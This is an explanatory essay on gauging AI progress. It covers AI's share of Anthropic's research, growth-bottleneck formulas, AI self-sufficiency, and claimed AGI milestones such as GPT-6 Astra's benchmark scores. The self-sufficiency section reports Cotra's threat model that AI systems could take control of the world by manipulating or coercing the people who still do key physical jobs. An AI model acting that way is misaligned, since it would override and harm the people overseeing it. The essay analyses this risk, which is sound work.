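Anthropic calls the index a prototype. Its own models produced the ratings and, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, drew on internal records such as Slack messages. Outsiders can't yet check the ratings, though Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators in. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be a rating error. The exact level is less certain, because the line between "collaborates" and "leads" depends on how closely a person was watching.

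The share of the work that AI does also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time the work would take without AI. If AI does the 26% it leads ten times as fast, makes the next 64% one and a half times as fast, and leaves the last 10% unchanged, the work takes about 55% of the original time, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if the tasks AI leads took no time, research would go only 1.9 times as fast.

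I made up those speeds, but the result fits Anthropic's own assessment. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company wrote that AI makes its research significantly faster, but that it does not believe the work is yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The number of agents also suggests that something other than labour is holding research back. Working around the clock, 30,000 agents put in as many hours as 126,000 people on a 40-hour week. If an hour of an agent's work were worth as much as an hour of a researcher's, Anthropic's pace should have far more than doubled. So either the agents are much less productive than researchers, or the extra work is held up by something that agents can't supply.

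People can slow down work that AI does quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes Anthropic's finding that human review has become the constraint now that Claude writes so much of the company's code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took.

Amdahl's law also sets a ceiling on the speed-up. A commenter in the forum discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* reasoned that if AI gives little help with even 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast. That ceiling would hardly matter, since a year of progress would still take less than four days. But the ceiling falls to ten times if AI can't speed up 10% of the work, and to two times if it can't speed up half. The commenter allowed that an AI with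 superhuman judgment about which experiments to run could partly make up for slow ones.

Experiments may well take up a large share. An agent can write the code for a test in minutes, but a training run that takes a week on a given set of chips still takes a week. Extra agents can plan more tests, but those tests compete for the same chips. Anthropic recognises that shortages of chips or energy could stall the trend, but according to The Decoder it considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, because a bottleneck has little visible effect until everything around it has become faster. Human review, for example, became a bottleneck only after Claude was writing most of the code.

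METR, which reviewed an earlier version of Anthropic's risk report, worried about the opposite mistake. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. A company could therefore pass the doubling point without being sure that it had.

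Faster research can go into safety as well as stronger models. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part driven by AI. Anthropic warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time but few chips. For the same reason, a chip shortage might slow safety research less than it slows the training of new models.

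### Economic growth and its bottlenecks

A few AI companies could speed up their own research while the rest of the economy hardly changed. Growth in the whole economy is harder, because most goods take both thinking and physical work. Imagine an economy where output Y depends on cognitive work A and physical work H, and both start at 1:

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/H)

If AI raises cognitive work tenfold and physical work stays the same, output rises to 1.82 times its original level. A hundredfold increase in cognitive work raises output to only 1.98 times that level, and no increase can raise it above twice that level. Similarly, a building firm with a hundred times as many architects and the same number of bricklayers would soon have more drawings than it could use.

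The limit depends on how easily one kind of work can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5 here, and if it were 2, the formula would be:

Y = (0.5√A + 0.5√H)²

Here a hundredfold increase in cognitive work raises output to about 30. Both formulas are special cases of a general formula that economists often use, as in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026). The table shows the general formula's results for four elasticities, with physical work fixed at 1.

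| Elasticity of substitution | Output when A = 10 | Output when A = 100 | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | No limit |

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software, but that was between AI and human effort in one industry, so it is only weak evidence about the whole economy. Thinking can sometimes replace physical work, as when better planning saves a delivery driver trips or a good diagnosis over the phone saves a plumber a visit. But someone still has to replace a broken pipe, so an elasticity of 2 seems too high for most physical work.

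Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the term "weak links" for inputs that hold back all the others. For example, a factory with excellent machines still stops when the electricity fails. In work on AI with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, he argued that growth may come to depend on tasks that are essential but hard to improve, however good machines become at the rest. The gain in output also depends on how large the automated part is. If AI provided unlimited amounts of a kind of work with a weight of 2% in the first formula instead of 50%, output would rise by only about 2% (1 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.02).

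Weak links also become expensive. If workers earn what an extra hour of their work adds to output, then in the first formula a hundredfold increase in cognitive work almost quadruples hourly pay for physical work and cuts hourly pay for cognitive work by more than 99.9%. A warehouse worker on $20 an hour would then earn about $78, and an employer would have good reason to buy the slow robot from the earlier example, which cost $46.67 per human-equivalent hour without an operator. Cheaper cognitive work could therefore make robots worth buying even if they got no better or cheaper.

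The limit disappears once machines also do the physical work. If A and H both rise a hundredfold, output rises a hundredfold in either formula. The machines can also make more machines. Suppose a robot takes 6,000 hours of work to make, including its share of the work in mines, chip factories and power stations, and then works 6,000 hours a year. If robots made only robots and none wore out, their number would double every year. If they spent a third of their time making robots, their number and their output of goods for people would both grow by a third each year. A human workforce can't grow this fast, because people take about 20 years to grow up.

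*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on how fast economies could grow. Trammell and Korinek cover models in which AI automates both production and research, so that more machines produce more ideas and the growth rate keeps rising. Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of growth far above historical rates by 2100 if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They add that regulation, physical limits or trouble controlling AI could prevent it. Some academic models produce growth of 30% a year or more, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). At that rate an economy doubles in under three years.

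At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He considers near-term adoption and thinks most of the tasks AI could take over are low in value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. His estimate is far below those of the explosive growth models mostly because he assumes AI will do part of today's desk work, while they assume machines will replace people nearly everywhere.

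Karger and colleagues also asked people to forecast growth under stated conditions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 185 economists, AI professionals and superforecasters completed their survey, and the researchers kept the answers of 159. The survey took eight hours on average and the experts earned $100 an hour, so they probably thought harder than people do in most surveys. But the researchers had contacted 4,866 experts, and only two of the 69 economists whose answers they kept came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel prize winners.

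The respondents first judged how far AI would get by 2030. In the slow scenario, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, they do the dishes as quickly as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive. In the rapid one, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people, but it did not have to be in use.

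The rapid scenario therefore includes cognitive superiority, embodiment and affordability, and leaves out only deployment. The economists gave it a 14% chance and the moderate scenario 47%, for a combined 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress. Yet their median growth forecast was 2.5% a year, only slightly above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2%.

| Median forecast of annual growth | Five years to 2030 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Five years to 2050 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
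|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Annual growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. That is a small gain from machines that can do most work as cheaply as people. Even in the first formula, where physical work doesn't improve, ten times as much cognitive work raises output by 82%. Spread over 20 years, that would add about three percentage points to annual growth, compared with one in the economists' forecast.

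The economists may expect firms to leave most of AI's abilities unused for a long time. In their written reasons, some pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned how long it takes to build power plants and data centres, or expected an ageing population and trade wars to offset part of the gain. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for the share of adults working or looking for work falls from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, and they attribute about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They still expect productivity growth to rise from the present 1% a year to 2% in 2030 and 2.5% in 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

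The economists also may not have taken the scenario literally. InvestmentNews reports that the survey prominently displayed historical data, which may have kept their answers close to past growth. Two people who imagined "rapid" progress may also have pictured very different machines.

The economists' forecast for 2030 is easy to defend, because in this scenario firms would have had the machines for only a short time. By 2050, firms would have had capable, affordable robots for 20 years, so the forecast of 3.5% growth is harder to defend. It would mean that AI had spread about as slowly as electric motors did, or that something other than labour was limiting output. Land, energy and materials could limit output, but the economists would have to expect them to do so very early.

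The medians also don't show how unsure the respondents were. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 80% range for growth in 2050 runs from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they pooled the answers, and the top of the AI experts' range reached the cap. A forecast of 2.5% in the ordinary case is therefore compatible with a real chance of much higher growth.

Disagreement about growth in 2050 came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI will improve. A perfect forecast of when AI surpasses people would therefore leave most of the disagreement about growth unresolved.

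Wide use of AI could reduce growth for a time. Chen models an economy where firms quickly replace office workers with AI, and the lost wages cut spending, which pushes other firms to automate to save money. The top fifth of American earners account for roughly 59% of consumer spending, and many of them do the desk work most exposed to AI. Chen describes the model as a stress test, not a forecast, and new jobs could prevent this spiral. The spiral requires low cost and fast deployment but no robots, so it could come before the boom that robots would make possible.

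### AI that could survive without people

An economy can grow quickly while people still do some of the work, but AI that could survive without people has to do all the work that keeps it running. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thought a self-sufficient AI population, meaning one that would keep copying itself if every human died, was possible within five years.

Planned Obsolescence describes what those AI systems would have to do. To stay switched on, they would need robots to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they could at first shrink their own models so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, they would have to mine quartz pure enough for chips, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the circuits and build new data centres and power stations. Later they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, which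 would require new science.

Human wages don't affect whether machines can sustain themselves, but the machines must produce more than they use up. If a robot takes 6,000 hours of robot work to make and breaks for good after working 4,000, the robot population will shrink however good the software is. Durability therefore matters even more for self-sufficient robots than for robots that work for an employer, who can order replacements from a factory staffed by people.

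In a joint interview with Cotra in Asterisk, Lee raised another difficulty by asking how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it might take decades, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that chip factories are so valuable that companies will train AI on those jobs before then. An AI that learned quickly could also do unfamiliar work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

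Cotra's reply is persuasive for the chip factories themselves but weaker for their thousands of suppliers, where companies have less incentive to train AI on each job, as Clara Collier, who interviewed her and Lee, suggested. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs. She also thinks superintelligent systems might not need humanoid robots, because they could design tiny machines that copy themselves as living cells do. Lee doubts that this could happen quickly, and robot shipments are not evidence either way.

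In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra separates three thresholds on the way to independence. She asks how much of an economic sector's output would be lost if all the people stopped work. Today, every major sector would lose 100%. Tractors make farms far more productive, but they would stand idle without farmers.

- A sector reaches adequacy when machines can first produce something without people, however slowly or badly.
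- It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would slow it down more than losing the people.
- It reaches supremacy when output would go up if the people left. Chess is already like this, since a person can only get in a computer's way.

The growth formulas illustrate the difference if A now stands for the work of AI systems and H for the work of people. In the first formula, output is zero when H is zero, so AI never reaches adequacy, however large A is. In the second, with A at 100, removing people cuts output by 17%, from 30.25 to 25. Removing AI would cut it to 0.25, so AI is far past parity. Cotra defines full automation of AI research as the point where firing all the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, and a loss of 17% would meet that test.

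She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, their equipment, power stations and everything else that AI systems run on. She thinks research adequacy is very close and may already have been reached. Nobody would notice, because no company would hand its research over to AI systems that could barely do it. She expects to see research adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, about five years after she wrote.

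Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a little under a 30% chance of full automation of research by the end of 2028, about twice the writer's earlier estimate.

Cotra places the production thresholds after the research ones. She expects AI that has overtaken human researchers to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Adequacy, parity and supremacy in production would then depend mostly on building enough robots and deploying AI widely enough. If AI still needed something like 100 million hours of recordings to control a robot well, companies would have to collect those recordings first, and research supremacy could come long before production adequacy.

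Production adequacy is roughly the same as bare self-sufficiency, which she thought more likely than not by early 2036. Her two forecasts therefore leave around five years between AI that outdoes all human researchers and AI that can keep its own power stations running. Lee, whose median for self-sufficiency is 50 years away, might accept much of her timeline for research but reject her timeline for production.

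Independence from human workers matters for extinction risk because AI systems that killed everyone while still relying on them would stop running too. But Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take control of the world while people still did key physical jobs, perhaps by manipulating or coercing them. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and wants researchers to track how that number falls. If it fell to a few thousand, AI systems would need to coerce or win over far fewer people.

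The table shows which of the four conditions each effect needs. It separates a one-off rise in output, which AI could cause through desk work alone, from growth that keeps accelerating.

| Effect | Cognitive superiority | Embodiment | Affordability | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single severe harm | In one dangerous skill | No, since people can do any physical steps | Only within the attacker's budget | No, one copy may be enough |
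| Faster AI research | In coding and research | No, unless chips become the limit | Only for a few rich companies | Only inside those companies |
| A one-off rise in output | In most desk work | No | Yes | Yes |
| Growth that keeps accelerating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence from people | Yes, including science and skilled trades | Yes | Not against wages, but machines must make more than they use up | Yes, along the whole AI supply chain |

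## Reading a claimed milestone

The headline "AGI is here" could refer to a system that breaks into banks or one that keeps power stations running without people. A reader needs to know which of the four conditions the system meets to predict its effects. Seven questions cover most of what the reader needs to find out.

| Question | What a useful answer contains | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| What tasks? | A set of tasks that somebody fixed before the test, and the share the system completed | Cognitive superiority |
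| Against which people? | Whether the comparison is with novices, typical workers or top specialists, and what tools they had | Cognitive superiority |
| In a body or on a screen? | Results from robots in places they had not seen before, or a plain statement that every task was on a computer | Embodiment |
| At what cost per success? | The full bill, including failed attempts and checking, beside the wage for the same work | Affordability |
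| With how much human help? | The share of successes that needed a person, and how long that person spent | Cognitive superiority and affordability |
| Available to whom? | The developer's own staff, chosen customers or anybody who pays | Deployment |
| Used by how many? | The number of regular users, and how much of their work they hand over | Deployment |

Few announcements answer all seven. If one is missing, the reader should treat it as unknown, though developers tend to publish their good numbers.

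The answers also have to describe the same system on the same test, and reports often get this wrong. *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, an article on the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, compares GPT-6 Astra's 100% on a hacking test with 5.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the older model's score on that test as 78.5%. The 5.5% comes from a harder test that uses recently discovered security flaws, on which Astra scored 39%. Astra did much better on both tests, but neither gap was as large as the one in the article.

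### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived".

Brockman's reasons were that models were now solving mathematical problems that had been open for 100 years, and that people could use them to speed up the economy and help in their own lives. He put particular weight on Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does, often much faster, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). But he left reporters to judge whether Astra qualified. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that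 OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he was even vaguer, saying he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

He had been more specific in April 2026. In a podcast transcript published by Versolexis, he described AGI as AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This definition leaves out robots, cost and the number of users, so it can be judged by evidence about computer use. By OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional tasks in real software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multistep work across business applications. Both tests are hard, and OpenAI gives no human scores for them, so these results don't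 show how a competent office worker would do. Still, a system that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer ought to score higher.

Huang offered neither a definition of AGI nor a test for it, so his post adds nothing to the evidence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about AI, complained within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, which trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors, so Huang had a commercial reason to welcome the model, though that doesn't make him wrong.

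In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests researchers have proposed over the decades. It noted that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Some of the proposed tests require a physical body. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, which resembles Newman's laundry test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The Society also lists benchmarks for robots in open settings and for driverless cars. Nobody has evaluated Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions, and OpenAI's launch results include no physical tests.

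The Society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

### Two scores for one model

The most widely quoted evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses, programs that pass the game to the model and return the model's moves. ARC Prize published the results and the cost of each complete run in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

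| Harness | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | Maximum | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% | $23,457 |

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. Every run used the same model.

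Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is the right one for comparing companies because every model is tested under the same conditions. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what customers could get from Astra if their software also preserved its reasoning. Business Standard likens this to a person remembering what they have just tried, but says anyone who quotes the 99.9% should mention the custom setup. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Many people shared a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that sets a score achieved with an adapter beside a standard one. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

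Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* raised another suspicion. A draft that OpenAI gave to journalists before the launch had a score of 98.6%, but the published page had 99.9%. ARC Prize recorded exactly these scores at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to its best setting. OpenAI says on its launch page that it reports the highest score at any effort. Picking the best of several runs inflates a model's score, but it made little difference here because all six adapter runs scored between 96.7% and 99.9%.

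At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for puzzle skill. For each level, the baseline is the median number of moves among the people who finished. Astra therefore learned these games in fewer moves than a typical person who could solve them. A comparison with expert players would be a harder test and would come closer to measuring cognitive superiority.

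People were much cheaper, however. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or about $17.78 a completed game. At that rate, the $18,817 cost of Astra's best run would have paid for nearly 1,060 completed games, far more than the test contains. ARC Prize also calculates that the energy a tester's brain uses in a session would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity, which is interesting for a theory of intelligence, but an employer's cost is the person's pay.

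More reasoning made the adapter runs cheaper. The run with no reasoning cost about a third more than the one at maximum effort, probably because a model that understands a game sooner wastes fewer moves. The cost of a single answer would not show this saving.

ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures only one part of intelligence, and he expects people to find trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. He may well be right, but a system can fail at some tasks that children find easy and still outdo professionals at other tasks.

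| Condition | What the evidence established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive superiority | Astra learns unfamiliar games with fixed rules in fewer moves than typical people, and it has set records in mathematics | Whether it beats skilled people at most desk work |
| Embodiment | It can paint with a robotic arm | Nearly all physical work |
| Affordability | It cost more than people on ARC-AGI-3, and its prices per token are 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol | Its cost per success against wages in ordinary jobs |
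| Deployment | OpenAI put it on sale, with advanced hacking tasks blocked | How many people use it, and for how much of their work |

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that nobody can judge whether Astra is AGI because the term has no stable definition. That is a good reason to stop arguing about the label, but it doesn't prevent anyone from filling in the table.

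### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI made a more precise claim on 6 September 2026, when it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The term means a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

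This definition covers several of the seven questions by specifying the kind of task, the human used for comparison and the role of human supervisors. It doesn't require robots, outside customers or a particular price, so the milestone concerns cognitive work inside one company.

The weak point of the claim is how much human help the agents needed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. That figure covers only tasks that succeeded. If agents succeeded on 60% of such tasks and half of those successes needed a person, only 30% of all attempts would succeed without help. These tasks are also shorter than the "few days" in the definition, and agents usually fail more often on longer tasks.

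An intervention could mean one sentence of advice or half a day of repairs. If a researcher spends 20 minutes rescuing a six-hour task, the agent has still saved more than five and a half hours. If she spends four hours, it has saved two at most, before counting the time she needs to check the result. The share of tasks with an intervention doesn't distinguish these cases, so estimating how much faster the research goes also requires the time spent on interventions. Human interns need supervision too, which OpenAI acknowledged in its choice of name. The claim is more modest than "AGI has arrived", and the evidence for it is correspondingly better.

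### AGI as a term in a contract

Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for access to its technology. Under the companies' earlier agreements, Microsoft's licence covered only systems that came before AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived. In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies defined AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

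A profit threshold is easy to check, unlike most definitions of intelligence. But profit depends on price, running costs and the number of customers, so the clause came closer to testing affordability and deployment than ability. A narrow product that sold extremely well could meet it without being able to do most jobs, and a highly capable system that OpenAI withheld for safety reasons would earn nothing. The wording "can generate" allowed for a system that had not yet earned the money, but judging such a system required a profit forecast, which is less certain than a recorded profit.

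OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms in October 2025. A panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run until 2032, even after AGI. A further agreement in April 2026 removed the AGI trigger. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of technological progress, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman told reporters at the Astra launch that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

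The change affects how much weight Brockman's claim deserves. Under the earliest terms, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's newest systems, and the two companies would probably have fought over it with lawyers and expert witnesses. In September 2026 Brockman could say "we're there" without any such consequence. But OpenAI also no longer has a contractual reason to declare AGI early, as it did when a declaration would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft. It still wants publicity, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" only days before the launch.

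### Cotra's forecasts, scored early

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra picked five kinds of activity and named two specific tasks for each. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing the harder one. She scored all ten in Planned Obsolescence as of 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

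| Activity | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a children's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
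| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour adventure as good as one of her favourites | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Done in spirit |

Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of completing each of five tasks by the end of December and a 20% chance for each of the other five, so she expected it to complete about five of the ten. By mid-August, with more than four months left, AI had clearly completed two and arguably two more. Cotra estimates that the milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. She adds that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so AI may be progressing more slowly on ordinary work.

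The children's party example shows why cost has to be considered separately from ability. Current agents seem able to do every part of the job, including emailing guests, tracking replies and ordering a cake. Yet Cotra knew of no documented case of an agent organising a whole party. Claude Fable thought it had probably happened without publicity, Sol thought it probably had not, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. She also suggested that agents might manage it only with more set-up effort and inference spending than anyone wants to devote to a child's party.

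Suppose a parent needs six hours to organise a children's party and values her time at $30 an hour, so doing it herself costs $180. If connecting an agent to her email, calendar and bank card takes four hours, worth $120, and running it costs $80, using the agent costs $200 and she is better off without it. An events company that organises 300 parties a year would need to set the agent up only once, which adds 40 cents a party, so the same agent could save it money on each party. The claim "AI can organise a children's party" might therefore be true for the company but not for the parent.

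The evidence is clearer for weddings. Cotra thinks the market incentive is so obvious that she would have heard about the first wedding an AI planned from start to finish. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence that it hasn't happened, whereas nobody would write a news story about a party for six-year-olds. She expects an agent's lapses in reliability and judgement to hurt most on a project the size of a wedding. If a wedding takes 60 bookings and decisions and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all 60 right only 55% of the time. The usual method of dividing the cost of a run by its chance of success doesn't help the couple, because they can't repeat the wedding until one goes well.

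Cotra's mathematics forecast was about AI agents writing a publishable paper. Agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified the results, but several people told her that agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write such a paper. She counted the milestone as met in spirit because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. For a reader who cares about automating mathematicians' whole job, it remains unmet.

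### Dismissing an advance that has no body or few users

Readers who ask about robots, costs and users can also make the mistake of dismissing a system because it falls short on one of them. OpenAI says on Astra's launch page that the system found and used two previously unknown software flaws during a single evaluation. The version on sale refuses such tasks, but the ability still matters to anyone whose software has similar flaws.

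A model can also advance on particular tasks without raising its average score. Live Science reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index of AI ability, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and found it about 75% more expensive per task on the index's tests. By OpenAI's figures, however, Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work at a computer, up from 22.4% for Sol. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra did worse than Sol on some tests, including customer support. Because progress was uneven, a forecaster needs the scores for the particular work she cares about.

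Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and longtime critic of language models, argues that people learn how the world works mostly by watching and acting in it, and that text is a poor substitute. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun compares this with all the text used to train a large language model. On this view, a model that has only read about the world will lack common sense, even if it passes many exams. Alliancy, a French technology magazine, reported in September 2026 that he still doesn't regard language models as a viable path to human-level intelligence.

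Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, take the opposite side in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 *Nature* commentary. They argue that today's language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards, since we don't expect people to be perfect or to master every field before we call them intelligent. They consider the demand for a body a prejudice that people apply only to machines. If aliens answered our questions by radio, we would think them intelligent without asking whether they could walk. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated mostly through text and a synthetic voice for much of his life, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

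The Hawking example supports only part of their case. He had moved, seen and handled things normally for about 20 years before his illness, so his life shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but LeCun's claim is about how intelligence develops. The radio example is better, but it assumes that a mind could reach that level without a body, which LeCun disputes. LeCun's own comparison also has a weakness, because counting bytes treats every second of vision as equally informative, although most of what a child sees is nearly the same as a moment before. Children born blind also grow up intelligent with far less data, though they can still touch and move things.

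Evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. Astra worked out the rules of games it had never seen and kept compact models of them in its notes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only repeat patterns from text. But those games have simple, fixed mechanics, and models controlling real robot arms fail at most tasks that a person can do with the same arms. LeCun's argument could therefore be right about physical skill but wrong about much desk work.

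Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that generality and level of intelligence are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By that standard, AGI arrived several years ago. AI researcher Joscha Bach disagrees because he expects a truly intelligent system to learn from much less text and computation than today's models need. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the term AGI, had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but faster.

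Speed alone can be worth a great deal to an employer if the system costs less than the hours it saves, even if Goertzel's remark makes it sound unimportant. For a forecaster, Astra's possible effects matter more than whether it deserves to be called "intelligent", and some of the most serious effects don't require a robot body.

Forrester accuses critics of a related error, moving the goalposts. It points to the ten tasks in Marcus's bet about AI, several of which it thinks describe superintelligence. According to the AGI Society, the bet's threshold is eight of the ten. The problem is clear once we ask which people the AI is being compared with. A test that only the best people in the world could pass is a fair test of superintelligence, but an ordinary professional would fail it too. Critics should state their standard before the next model comes out, and companies should state theirs before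 announcing that they have met it.

### One headline, rewritten

Huang's three words leave out every qualifier. A version that a reader could check would be much longer:

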